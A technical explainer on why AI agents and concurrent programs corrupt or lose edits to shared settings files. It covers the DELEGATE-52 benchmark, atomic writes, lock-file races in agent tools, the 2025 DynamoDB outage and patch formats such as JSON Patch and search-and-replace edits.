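*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), from Microsoft Research, introduced DELEGATE-52, the largest test of how well models preserve documents over repeated edits. The benchmark has 310 work environments across 52 fields, including accounting, music notation, crystallography and Python programming. Each environment has a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, several possible editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

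A test like this normally needs a correct answer for every edit. Laban and colleagues avoid that by pairing each instruction that transforms a document with another that reverses the change. For example, a model first splits an organization's accounts into a separate file for each expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges those files back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result is equivalent to the original.

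For each field, the researchers wrote a program that parses the original and final documents and scores their similarity from 0 to 100. The score reflects content, not appearance. If a recipe's 200 g of butter becomes 0.2 kg, the score stays the same, but if it becomes 800 g, the score drops. Each run had ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and each round trip after the first started from the previous one's output.

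All 19 models in the test lost content. These are the scores of the best three and, for comparison, an older model:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the best three models lost about 25% of the content by the end, and the average across all 19 was about half. Most of the loss came from a few big mistakes. Round trips that lost at least 10 points, which Laban and colleagues counted as critical failures, account for over 80% of the total. Even with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of runs had at least one critical failure. So a few successful edits are weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

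The type of damage also differed between models. Weak models mostly left elements out. With the two Claude models, missing elements explained only about a quarter of the loss, and the rest came from elements that were present but wrong. Such errors are harder to catch in an access policy, because counting the members before and after an edit would reveal a missing name but not an altered one.

Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98 after 20 interactions. Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work at that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached it in only 11 of the 52 fields.

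Configuration files resemble Python code more than recipes, but the published averages don't score them separately. After a single round trip, GPT 5.2 scored 95.6 on "Code & Configuration", compared with 97.3 on science and engineering and 89.9 on everyday documents. "Code & Configuration" also includes spreadsheets, so the score for configuration files alone could be higher or lower. Across all documents, GPT 5.2 did better when the text was repetitive and dense with punctuation, as many configuration files are.

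GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000, which suggests that long policies are at greater risk of damage than short ones.

#### Why tools didn't help

Laban and colleagues also gave four of the GPT models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python code. Final scores were about six points lower on average with the tools, and about three points lower for GPT 5.4, even though a program can change part of a file without retyping the rest.

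Even with tools, the models often still wrote out whole files. GPT 4.1 mostly did this and made only about 10% of its changes by running code, while GPT 5.4 used code for 45%. With tools, the models also processed two to five times as much input. They had no tool for narrow changes, such as Claude Code's Edit, although they could have made such changes in Python. The experiment therefore shows only that access to a file system and Python isn't enough to make a model edit narrowly, not that narrow editing tools fail.

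#### How far the results apply to settings

Adding cy to a policy is much easier than splitting a set of accounts and putting it back together. DELEGATE-52 excludes tasks that a short program could complete, and many of its tasks restructure the whole document. The 25% loss is therefore a poor estimate of the damage from changing one key. Davineni's 97.6% is a better guide, at least for a strong model and a familiar format.

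Varying the tasks also made the results worse. GPT 5.4 ended at about 87 when it repeated a single pair of edits ten times, compared with 67 when the tasks alternated. An agent that maintains an access policy mostly adds and removes members, which is more like the repeated edits. But if each edit independently had Sonnet's 2.4% chance of failure, 20 edits would include at least one failure 38% of the time.

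Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and the tool setup as simple. Commercial systems can add format-specific tools and checks between steps, which should catch some of these errors.

The newest model in the test, GPT 5.4, dates from March 2026, and its successors probably score higher. GPT 4o, whose tested version is 16 months older, scored 14.7, so this family of models has improved quickly. Better models should also make fewer mistakes when they retype a policy, but they can't restore a comment that a parser removed before they saw the file, or supply a password that the server returned as asterisks.

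## What goes wrong when other programs write the same file or setting?

Saving a file usually takes at least two steps. The program opens the file, which empties it, and then writes the new contents. Another program that reads the file between those steps gets nothing, or only the first part of the new text. Suppose a team keeps the access policy from the running example in a file called `access.json`, and the agent saves a version that includes cy. A file server that checks the policy at the wrong instant may find this:

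```
{"members": ["ana", "b
```

When a server can't read its settings, nobody notices if it keeps using its last good copy. If it stops with an error, everybody loses access for a while. If it treats the unreadable settings as missing and saves its defaults over them, as the coding agent pi did, the original settings are permanently lost.

Programs that watch a settings file run a higher risk, because they read it as soon as it changes, when the write may still be in progress. Wave, a terminal program, had this problem until February 2026. Copilot (2026), in *Make Wave home config writes atomic and serialized*, explained that Wave's direct writes could expose a truncated file to its own watcher. (Copilot is GitHub's coding agent, so in this case an agent wrote the repair.)

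Two programs that save at the same moment can also produce a file that neither of them wrote. Suppose one saves `{"retries":10}` and the other saves `{"retries":1}`. Both empty the file, and the first writes its 14 characters. The second then writes its 13 characters over the beginning, and the last character of the longer text remains:

```
{"retries":1}}
```

In *Kilocode CLI Race Condition*, ActaVerba reported an extra closing brace of this kind in the settings of Kilo Code, another coding agent, after running several copies in parallel. Overlapping writes are a likely cause, and they could happen without anyone changing a setting. Kilo Code saved its configuration every time it loaded it, to fill in defaults, so starting three copies caused three writes.

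### Writing to a temporary file first

The standard cure is what *To BLOB or Not To BLOB*, a paper that compares databases with file systems, calls a "safe write":

1. Write the complete new version to a temporary file, normally in the same folder.
2. Flush it, which means waiting until the operating system has put the data on the disk.
3. Rename the temporary file to the permanent name, which replaces the old file.

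According to the Linux manual page *rename(2)*, renaming a new file over an old one replaces it atomically, so other programs never find the name missing. They open either the old file or the new one, and both are complete.

The flush protects against crashes and power failures. Operating systems reorder writes for speed, so without a flush the new name could reach the disk before the contents do. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) points out that this protection depends on every layer below the program, down to the drive, handling the flush correctly.

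Few agent tools use this method, according to *Resilient Write* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a safer file-writing tool for coding agents. A June 2026 update fixed a bug in Claude Code's Write and Edit tools that had left empty or truncated files on network drives and in cloud-synced folders (Classmethod, *Claude Code v2.1.179 to v2.1.181 Major Updates*, 2026).

Writing to a temporary file and then renaming it prevents broken files but not lost updates. If the agent read `access.json` before another process removed `dee`, its temporary file lists `ana`, `bo`, `dee` and `cy`. The rename atomically replaces the current file with that list, leaving a valid file that gives `dee` access again.

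Agyemang and colleagues treat the two problems separately. Their tool always uses the temporary file. It can also compare the current file with a fingerprint of the version the agent read and reject the write if they differ. This comparison is optional, and it happens before the tool writes the temporary file, so another program could still change the original file between the comparison and the rename.

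### Lock files

A lock can prevent lost updates if every writer holds it from the read through the write. Unix programs commonly use one of two kinds. A program can call `flock` to request a lock on an open file from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Or it can create an extra file, such as `access.json.lock`, using an option that makes the creation fail if the file already exists. The program that creates the file holds the lock and deletes the file when finished.

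Both kinds of lock are normally advisory, which means they bind only programs that check them. The Linux manual page *flock(2)* states that a process with suitable permissions can ignore the lock and use the file anyway. If the process that revokes dee takes a lock, but the agent edits `access.json` with a general tool for writing files, the lock does not stop the edit.

However, Linux has enforced these locks on some Windows-style network shares since version 5.5, so the agent's write would fail with an error there. The same command can overwrite a colleague's change on a local disk but fail on a shared drive.

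`flock` locks the open file, not its name, so it can fail when a program saves by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. One program can then hold a lock on the old file while another locks the new one, and neither lock blocks the other. Programs avoid this by locking a separate file that no program replaces.

The two kinds of lock differ most after a crash. The kernel releases its lock when the process ends, but a lock file stays on the disk. Other programs then have to decide whether the process that created the file is still running or the file is a leftover, called a stale lock.

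### How OpenClaw's locks failed

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, keeps a JSON list of how many tokens its model calls have used. To add a record, it reads the list, appends the record and writes the whole list back.

OpenClaw first used an in-memory queue to order these writes. But each OpenClaw process has its own queue, so two processes could read the same list, and the later write would erase the earlier record. OpenClaw's *fix(usage-log): add cross-process file lock to prevent write races* added a lock file. A process that finds the lock file tries again every 50 milliseconds for up to five seconds. If the file is still there, the process deletes it, in case the holder has crashed, and writes to the list without creating its own lock.

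If the holder was only slow, two processes are now writing. When the slow one finishes, it deletes whatever lock file it finds, which may by then belong to a third process. Another change, *fix(usage-log): write via temp file and atomic rename to prevent corruption*, stopped a crash in the middle of a write from cutting the list short, but it didn't affect which process could write when.

A later version of the lock tests whether the existing lock file is stale before deleting it. jiarung (2026), in *fix(file-lock): guard stale-lock reclaim with inode identity check*, described how two waiting processes could still end up inside together:

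| Step | Process A | Process B | Lock file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds that the lock is stale | Finds that the lock is stale | Stale |
| 2 | Deletes it and creates its own | | A's |
| 3 | Starts its read-modify-write | Deletes the lock file | None |
| 4 | Continues | Creates its own lock and starts too | B's |

B's deletion in step 3 relies on a check from step 1, when the name still referred to the old file. The fix is to compare inode numbers, which identify files on a disk regardless of their names. B records the file's inode number before testing for staleness and checks it again just before deleting. If the number has changed, B does not delete the file.

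This makes the gap much smaller but doesn't close it, because A can still replace the file between the comparison and the deletion. Some file systems also give a new file the inode number of one just deleted, and B would then mistake A's new lock for the stale one. In jiarung's test, two tasks within a single process find the same stale lock and must not overlap. The test checks the common case but can't rule out these rarer ones.

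Renaming a lock file that seems abandoned is a safer way to clear it. According to the documentation of a Go function on pkg.go.dev, only one process can succeed in renaming the file, so two can't both reclaim the same lock. The function moves the lock file aside, checks whether its owner is still active, and puts the file back if so. There is a small risk here too, because another process could take the file's usual name during the check.

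A lock's owner can also get stuck without crashing. OpenClaw locks a session's transcript while it waits for a model to respond. If the call never returned, for example because the user's quota ran out midway, the lock stayed. The usual test for a stale lock checks whether the owner's process is still running, and it was, so the test did not identify the lock as stale.

OpenClaw's *fix: release stale session locks and add watchdog for hung API calls* added a check that runs once a minute and removes any lock held for more than five minutes. Removing a lock doesn't by itself stop the code that held it, so if the model responds in the sixth minute, the old holder may write at the same time as a new one. A longer limit would make that less likely but would keep other programs waiting longer after a real failure. This tradeoff rarely arises in ordinary programs because they hold locks for milliseconds.

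Waiting for a lock can also cause problems. Steinberger reported in *fix: replace file-based session store lock with in-process Promise chain mutex* that an installation with 1,159 sessions had 25 lock timeouts and 157 stuck sessions in three hours. The stuck sessions lasted more than six minutes on average. The change put a queue in front of the lock so that tasks within one process no longer compete for the file, and kept the lock file for other processes.

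OpenClaw's *Gateway lock* (2025) describes how the program used a kernel lock to make sure that only one copy of its central process ran on a machine. The kernel releases the lock however the process ends, which avoids stale locks and makes a leftover file harmless. A process that hangs still holds the lock, because it hasn't ended.

### Claude Code's own settings

Claude Code keeps login data, settings and cached information in `~/.claude.json`, a file in the user's home folder. All of a user's sessions share this file, even when they work on different projects. In February 2026, a user running two sessions on Windows counted 16 corruptions of the file in about an hour. The damaged copies ranged from 157 bytes to about 18 kilobytes.

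Claude Code detected the half-written file, set it aside and restored the last good backup, and both sessions carried on. But the backup didn't contain anything written since it was made, so restoring it caused a lost update. The list of features that Anthropic had enabled for the account reverted to an outdated version, and the user's remote-control feature stopped working.

Claude Code already had both safe writes and locks. 4RH1T3CT0R7, in *RFC: Fix race condition in ~/.claude.json concurrent writes*, decompiled version 2.1.59 and found three ways around them:

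- If the rename failed, which can happen on Windows, the program emptied the file and wrote to it directly.
- If the program couldn't get the lock, it saved without one.
- If it read a half-written file, it didn't wait a moment and try again.

The first two fallbacks take effect when several sessions are competing for the file, which is when the protection matters most. OpenClaw's five-second limit has the same flaw. When agents run in parallel, saving anyway removes the protection from all of them, though it can seem helpful to a programmer who pictures a single user with a stuck lock.

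4RH1T3CT0R7 proposed that Claude Code retry the safe write and the lock instead of bypassing them. 4RH1T3CT0R7 also found 74 places in the code that save the file, and recommended combining writes and moving frequently changed data into a separate file, so that updating a cache would no longer rewrite the user's login data. Fewer writes to the shared file would also mean fewer conflicts, according to the collision formula.

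Anthropic fixed the fault without merging this proposal. IsDown's *Claude Code showing "JSON Parse error: Unexpected EOF"* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notices, dates the surge in competing writes to version 2.1.59 and the repair to version 2.1.61, released on February 26. Anthropic's changelog lists the repair as a fix for concurrent writes that corrupted the file on Windows. An earlier release that day fixed corruption that could erase login data when several copies of Claude Code ran at once.

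The underlying race was probably older than version 2.1.59, since 4RH1T3CT0R7 linked it to more than 30 reports going back to June 2025. Some files also remained damaged after the repair, or were damaged later. Classmethod lists a June 2026 fix for a crash at startup when `.claude.json` contained corrupted entries, but does not say what had corrupted them.

### Programs that save their settings on exit

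Some programs read their settings when they start, keep them in memory, and write them back when they exit. Transmission, a file-sharing program, does this with a file called `settings.json`. Transmission's *Editing Configuration Files* tells users to close the program before they edit the file, because otherwise the old settings come back. An agent that doesn't know this can lose its change through an apparently careful routine:

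1. It edits `settings.json` while Transmission is running.
2. It reads the file again and finds the new value.
3. It restarts Transmission so that the new value takes effect.
4. Transmission saves its old settings as it shuts down, then starts again and reads them.

The agent's check in step 2 succeeds, but the restart that should apply the change erases it. Users described the same behaviour in a 2017 forum thread, *settings.json file is re-written by restarting the service*.

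This is a lost update in which Transmission is the slow writer. Its read-modify-write lasts from startup to shutdown, which may be weeks, and any outside edit in that time may be lost. A safe write by the agent doesn't help, and a lock would help only if Transmission held it the whole time it was running. The agent can stop Transmission, edit the file and start it again. It can also send the change to the running program with `transmission-remote`, as a reply in the forum thread *Another setting.json thread* advises. Transmission then updates its copy in memory and saves the right value when it exits.

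Agents' own software may have the same problem. cybersader (2026), in *Upstream comment posted on anthropics/claude-code#25032*, found that Claude Code's lists of past sessions were up to 93 days out of date for 14 projects on one machine. The user suspects that Claude Code saves an old copy from memory when it shuts down, but nobody has confirmed this.

### Controllers that restore their own version

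A controller is a program that repeatedly compares a setting with its recorded desired value and restores that value if the two differ. This difference is called drift. An agent's edit can look exactly like drift, in which case the controller will undo it.

Cloudron, a platform for running apps on one's own server, does something similar whenever an app restarts. A user edited Transmission's settings by hand to operate it from another device, but Cloudron reset the entry that controls whether remote programs have to log in. In the discussion *App overwrites manual settings.json changes on restart*, which included WiseMetalhead, the Cloudron team considered setting the entry only once, at installation, but decided that this would be too insecure. WiseMetalhead switched to a different program.

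With an agent, such a disagreement can turn into a loop. Suppose a program copies the member list from personnel records into the access policy every ten minutes. The agent adds cy to the policy, and the program's next run removes cy, who isn't in those records yet. If the agent checks again later, it may conclude that its write failed and repeat it. Cy can keep gaining and losing access indefinitely as the two undo each other's changes, even though every write succeeds.

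To end the loop, somebody has to add Cy to the personnel records, where the controller gets its list. Switching the controller off would also end it, but the controller may be enforcing a security rule, as in Cloudron's case. The controller can also repair the agent's mistakes. If the agent restores dee from an outdated copy, a controller removes dee again within ten minutes, while a script that revokes access only once would not.

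An agent can easily miss the pattern because each reversal looks like an isolated failure, so a log of changes helps. Since February 2026, Claude Code has been able to run a script whenever a configuration file changes during a session, and Anthropic suggests using this to audit or block the changes.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

On October 19, 2025, two automated programs updating the same settings caused a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). No language model was involved, but the case is useful because AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains each step and the programs already had several of the usual protections.

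DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. Its web addresses point to a large and changing set of machines, so software keeps the DNS records up to date. A program called the Planner regularly produces a plan that lists the machines for each address. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently so that updates continue if one fails. Each copy checks for new plans and applies them one address at a time, replacing the old plan for that address in full.

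Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. Normally it finishes soon afterwards. On October 19, one Enactor had unusually long delays and had to retry several addresses while the others carried on:

| Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Record for DynamoDB's main address in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that its plan is new, then gets held up at other addresses | | An earlier plan |
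| Keeps retrying | Applies a much newer plan to every address | The newer plan |
| Reaches the main address and applies its old plan | Starts a clean-up of old plans | The old plan |
| | Deletes the old plan | Empty |

The delayed Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor wrote its plan. The overwrite alone would have left the address with an outdated list of machines. The clean-up then deleted that plan because it was many generations old, even though it was now in use, which left the address with no machines. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so people had to repair it by hand.

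Programs that needed a new connection to DynamoDB through this address began to fail at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later and had restored the DNS records by 2:25 AM. The disruption continued because the service that starts new virtual machines depended on DynamoDB and had built up a backlog. AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 PM.

The Enactors made each replacement in a transaction, so two of them couldn't leave a mixture of plans at one address. But the transaction, like an atomic rename, didn't prevent an old plan from replacing a newer one. Checking the plan's age as part of each write, instead of once at the beginning, could have prevented this. The clean-up also relied on the assumption that no Enactor would still be applying a plan that old.

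This combination was rare because an Enactor seldom takes that long between its check and its write, though an agent often does. One outage isn't enough to estimate how often such failures happen, but it shows that a race can go unnoticed in carefully designed automation as long as the writers are fast. Adding a slower agent to existing scripts can expose such races.

Later that morning, another automated system began to undo its own changes. AWS runs health checks that remove failing machines from DNS and return them once they recover. New machines were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy ones failed a check, passed the next and failed again. This switching overloaded the health checks, and the resulting delays triggered a failover that took more capacity out of service. Engineers turned that failover off at 9:36 AM. AWS has since announced a limit on how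 much capacity a load balancer can remove through such a failover. It also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race.

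## Does letting the agent send only the change solve the problem?

A patch contains only the change, so outdated or mistyped values elsewhere in the agent's copy don't overwrite the shared configuration. Ideally, "add cy" and "remove dee" both take effect, whichever arrives first. Several patch formats come close to this, differing mainly in how they identify the part to change.

### JSON Merge Patch

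The simplest format looks like the setting itself with everything unchanged left out. Hoffman and Snell (2014), in *JSON Merge Patch*, define how a server applies such a patch, key by key. A null deletes the key. An object makes the server repeat the procedure inside that object. Any other value replaces the old one, or adds a new one if the key didn't exist. Suppose a server stores the access policy like this:

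```json
{"folder": "reports", "members": ["ana", "bo", "dee"]}
```

The patch `{"folder": "archive"}` changes the folder and leaves the members alone, so two writers who change different keys no longer erase each other's work. The agent also doesn't have to send back values it can't reproduce. If the server shows a password as asterisks, the agent can leave the password out of the patch, and the server keeps the real one.

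Lists are the weak point, because a merge patch can only replace a list as a whole. To add cy, the agent has to send this:

```json
{"members": ["ana", "bo", "dee", "cy"]}
```

If the other process has revoked dee since the agent read the policy, this patch gives dee access again, just as a whole replacement would. With a long list, the model also has to retype every other name correctly.

The problem goes away if the server stores each member as a key, as in `{"members": {"ana": true, "bo": true, "dee": true}}`. The agent then sends `{"members": {"cy": true}}`, the process sends `{"members": {"dee": null}}`, and the final members are ana, bo and cy whichever request arrives first. But the interface's designer chooses the layout, and Google Cloud's policies keep their members in lists.

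Since null means "delete", a merge patch can't store a null. If a program takes `"expires": null` to mean that access never expires, a patch with that entry deletes the key, and the program may then apply a default expiry date. The format also doesn't require the server to preserve spacing, key order or the precision of numbers, so the server's parser can still cause some of the same round-trip damage as an agent's script.

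A server can also implement the format wrongly. Sahin and Arcuri (2026), in *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios*, explain why this is easy to do in languages such as Java and Kotlin. Programs there usually load a request into an object with fixed fields, so a field the request left out looks the same as one it set to null. A server that treats both as deletions deletes every field the patch leaves out. If it ignores both, it reports success on the request to remove dee but leaves dee in place.

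Sahin and Arcuri built nine checks of this kind into EvoMaster, a program that tests web interfaces by sending them generated requests. Their check for merge patches reads a resource, patches it, reads it again and looks for changes in fields that the patch omitted. It found the fault they had planted in an artificial interface, but none in 36 real ones. The result isn't very reassuring, because few of the nearly 1,500 operations in those interfaces used PATCH, and the check can't detect a server that ignores nulls.

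The opposite mistake did appear in nine of the 36. A PUT request should replace the whole resource, but these servers kept old values for fields that the request left out. An agent that tried to delete a setting by omitting it from a PUT request could find it still there.

### JSON Patch and the danger of positions

Bryan and Nottingham (2013), in *JSON Patch*, take a different approach, in which a patch is a list of operations that the server carries out in order. There are six: `add`, `remove`, `replace`, `move`, `copy` and `test`. Each has a path to the place it applies to, such as `/members/2` for the third member, since positions count from zero. A dash stands for the end of a list, so this patch appends cy:

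```json
[{"op": "add", "path": "/members/-", "value": "cy"}]
```

The patch doesn't mention dee and therefore can't restore dee's access. The process that revokes dee has a harder job, because JSON Patch has no way to say "remove the item whose value is dee". It has to give a position, and dee was at position 2 when the process read the list. If the agent's patch arrives first, the result depends on where the agent put cy:

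| Agent inserts cy at | List before the removal | Removed by `remove /members/2` |
|---|---|---|
| The start | cy, ana, bo, dee | bo |
| Its alphabetical place | ana, bo, cy, dee | cy |
| The end | ana, bo, dee, cy | dee |

In the first case, Bo loses access and Dee keeps it, with no error. A retry can also remove the wrong person. If the process removes dee from the list in the last row but never gets the reply, it may send the same request again, which removes cy.

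The `test` operation prevents both mistakes:

```json
[
  {"op": "test", "path": "/members/2", "value": "dee"},
  {"op": "remove", "path": "/members/2"}
]
```

If position 2 holds anyone but dee, the test fails and the whole patch fails with it. The process can then read the list again and find dee's new position. An HTTP PATCH request must take effect completely or not at all, so a failed test also cancels the operations before it. A script that applies a patch to a local file has to ensure this itself by saving the file only after every operation has succeeded.

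Identifying items by position would be even riskier in Google Cloud's policy format if its interface accepted such patches, because the roles are also in a list. An agent might add cy at `/bindings/0/members/-` to let Cy read files. If somebody had just inserted an administrator role at the top of the list, Cy would become an administrator. A test that `/bindings/0/role` is still the file-reading role would catch this.

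Language models also make mistakes with positions. *JSON Whisperer* (Duanis, Greenstein-Messica and Habba, 2025) tested models on writing JSON Patches for descriptions of film scenes, each with a list of shots. The models often failed to account for later shots moving forward when one was removed, or counted from one instead of zero. The paper's remedy, EASE, gives every list item a short key, such as `ax`, and stores the order separately. On tasks that rearranged or filtered lists, EASE raised GPT-4o mini's average quality score, assigned by another model, from 0.54 to 0.83. Stable keys also help with concurrent writers, because `ax` refers to the same shot no matter what anybody inserts before it.

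### Search-and-replace edits

Coding agents mostly change files by quoting some old text and giving its replacement, as Claude Code's Edit tool does. The quotation locates the change and also serves as a small check that this part of the file is still as the agent remembers it. Suppose the policy is a text file with two lists:

```json
{
  "viewers": ["ana", "bo", "dee"],
  "editors": ["ana", "bo", "dee"]
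}
```

If an agent quotes only `["ana", "bo", "dee"]`, the edit is ambiguous because that text occurs twice. A tool that requires a unique match rejects the edit, and the agent has to quote more, for instance by including `"viewers":`. A tool that takes the first match edits the right list only if that list comes first.

If the other process removes dee from the viewers before the edit arrives, the longer quotation won't match anything in the file. The edit fails, and the agent reads the file again, as it should. If the agent had instead quoted only `"viewers": ["ana",` and inserted cy after ana, the edit would still work after dee's removal, and dee would stay out. A longer quotation checks more of the file, but harmless changes make it fail more often.

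Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how safely different kinds of edit apply when a file changes after the agent reads it. The test used 640 edits to 224 Python files, and fixed the correct result of each edit in advance. It then shifted the lines or changed the indentation before applying the edits:

| How the edit finds its place | Correct result | Wrong result without an error |
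|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

In the remaining cases, the edit failed with an error, so the agent could have tried again. The zeros also depend on the tool rejecting ambiguous quotations. When Althoubi let the tool use the first match, 2.0% of edits with exact quotations silently changed the wrong place. Approximate matching was much more dangerous for edits with several parts, where each quotation was shorter, and 39% of those edits went wrong without an error.

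Ambiguous quotations are common enough to matter. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) tested search-and-replace on three collections of edits to documents and programs. The method produced the exact intended text in only 81–94% of cases, depending on the collection, and the paper attributes the failures to ambiguous quotations.

Models also edit more reliably when they quote the text to be changed than when they give its line numbers. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) compared edit formats on 210 repair tasks at Meta. With detailed instructions, Llama-405B solved 53% of them using search-and-replace, 30% using the standard diff format and 26% using a format that lists changed lines by number. The standard format also includes line numbers, and the model sometimes gave ones that didn't exist. Showing the model a numbered copy of the file may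 not be enough to fix this. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), models were given numbered copies, and diffs located by line number still scored far below complete rewrites.

Exact quotations fail often, so tool developers are tempted to loosen the matching. The edit tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine methods in turn, starting with an exact match. A later method accepts text if the first and last lines fit and the middle is roughly similar. This lets many edits with a wrong space or indent succeed, but it can also bring back the lost update. Suppose the file has one member per line, and the agent quotes the whole viewers list, including dee, and replaces it with a list that adds cy. If the process has removed dee in the meantime, the exact match fails, as it should. But the first and last lines still fit and the middle is similar, so the looser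 method would probably accept the shorter list and replace it with the agent's version, which puts dee back. Althoubi's test moved and reindented text but didn't change the quoted content, so its 2.3% doesn't cover this case.

Even a narrow edit usually rewrites the whole file on disk, because the tool reads the current file, replaces the quoted text and saves the result. The gap between reading and saving is only milliseconds, but the tool still needs a safe write. A program that saves its settings on exit, such as Transmission, will still overwrite the edit.

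### Appends and drop-in directories

If a file has one entry per line, an agent can add `cy` by appending a line, without reading or rewriting the existing lines. On a local disk, the operating system puts each append at the current end of the file, so two programs that append at the same time don't erase each other's lines. Appending doesn't work for a JSON list, which needs its closing bracket after the last item. It can also fail in a plain list if the last line doesn't end with a line break. If that line is `dee`, appending `cy` produces `deecy`, so Dee loses access and Cy doesn't get any.

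A retried append can leave a second `cy` line. Many programs ignore the duplicate, but if somebody later tries to revoke Cy's access and removes only one of the two lines, Cy still has access. JSON Patch has the same problem when an `add` to `/members/-` is retried.

An operation that appears to replace data may append to it instead. Sahin and Arcuri found a real interface whose PUT operation, `update`, added a new element to a list on every call. Software between an agent and a server may automatically repeat a PUT after a network problem, because the web standard defines repeating a PUT as harmless. The list could therefore gain duplicates even though the agent sent its request once.

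Appending can't remove dee. A drop-in directory handles both changes by giving each entry its own file:

```
access.d/
  ana
  bo
  dee
```

If each entry is a separate file in a directory, the agent can create the file `cy` while another process deletes the file `dee`, and neither touches anything else. On many Linux systems, cron has such a directory, `/etc/cron.d`, in addition to each user's table, and each package can install its own schedule there. A retry is harmless if the agent reuses the same file name, but a new name could create a duplicate entry.

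Problems return when two files set the same option. Programs typically read the files in alphabetical order, but they differ in which setting they use. In `sudo`, which controls who may run commands as an administrator, the last matching rule applies. The OpenSSH server, which handles remote logins, uses the first value it reads for most options. If an agent has learned to name its files `99-override` so that they take precedence, this would work in `sudo`, but OpenSSH would usually use the value from the earlier file instead.

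A file's name can also determine whether a program reads it. `sudo` skips files in its directory whose names contain a dot, while OpenSSH is commonly set up to read only names ending in `.conf`. So OpenSSH may read a file named `cy.conf`, but `sudo` would ignore it. An agent that only checks whether the file exists would report success in both cases.

### "Append cy" and "ensure that cy is a member"

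These two instructions have the same effect the first time, but only the second is safe to repeat. If *S* is the set of members, the operations in the running example are:

Ensure that cy is a member: *S* → *S* ∪ {cy}

Ensure that dee is not a member: *S* → *S* \ {dee}

A set contains each member at most once, so carrying out the first operation again changes nothing. The two operations also commute, which means that their order doesn't affect the result:

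(*S* ∪ {cy}) \ {dee} = (*S* \ {dee}) ∪ {cy}

If the list starts as ana, bo and dee, adding cy and removing dee gives ana, bo and cy in either order. Neither writer needs a current copy of the list, and for these changes it doesn't matter how long each waits between reading and writing.

The order of operations on the same member still matters. Suppose an agent granted dee access, the reply got lost, and the process then revoked dee's access. If the agent now repeats "ensure that dee is a member", dee regains access. Resending a whole document causes the same problem, but it can undo a later change to any part of the policy, while repeating this operation can only undo a change to the same entry.

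Designers also have to decide what "ensure" means when the member already exists with different details. Suppose cy has temporary access, stored as `"cy": {"expires": "2027-01-01"}`. A JSON Patch `add` at `/members/cy` with the value `{}` replaces the whole entry, which makes the access permanent. A merge patch of `{"members": {"cy": {}}}` keeps the expiry date. Deleting an absent key does nothing with a merge patch but gives an error with JSON Patch's `remove`.

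Some tools offer an "ensure" command for a service that accepts only whole documents. The command does the read-modify-write itself, so it can still overwrite another writer's change unless the tool also checks the version.

### How well models write patches

Early evidence slightly favoured patches over whole files. In the 2023 paper that introduced SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, Claude 2 did better when it wrote patches than when it regenerated entire files, but it solved fewer than 5% of the tasks either way. This result is weak evidence about current models.

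Duanis and colleagues report that patches with EASE and some worked examples cut the output by 31% and kept quality within 5% of complete rewriting. The 5% figure holds for their measure of whether a patch changed the right places, but the gap was larger when a model judged the quality of the content. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.85 for its patches and 0.96 for its rewrites, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.75 and 0.85. One reason Duanis and colleagues give is that a model writing a patch often changes a detail in one place and misses others that should change with it. For example, a patch that renames a character may leave the old name in later scenes. The models are old and the roughly 400 test cases are synthetic, so the size of the difference may not carry over to newer models or to settings files.

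Kikuta (2026), in *What Else Needs Fixing?*, tested newer models for this kind of omission. In each case, a user and a model build up a JSON document in conversation, followed by a request that mentions only one change. The model must write a JSON Patch that makes that change and every other change it requires. The nine subjects include software deployment settings and plans for who gets access to what. For instance, when an employee's role changes, their permission group, spending limit and required training may have to change too.

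Given both the document and the conversation, six models produced exactly the right document in 68.3% to 93.0% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 mini did best. Most errors were missing changes rather than unnecessary or wrong ones. Having the model write several patches and choose one improved results. Keeping only the changes common to all the patches made results much worse, because it discarded correct changes that some patches had missed.

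Kikuta didn't compare patches with complete rewrites, so the omissions may have more to do with understanding the request than with the format. They do show a drawback of judging an edit by how little it changes. A patch that adds only cy is wrong if the company also keeps a count of members or a separate list of people who need security training, even though it makes the smallest change.

### PatchOptic

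A program can check a patch before applying it, which is harder with a complete document because the intended change isn't separate from the rest. Bai and Cai (2026), in *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates*, built a system around this idea. For every step of a task, somebody declares three things in advance:

- which parts of the shared data the model may see
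- which parts its patch may change
- which existing values the patch may use, for example by copying them

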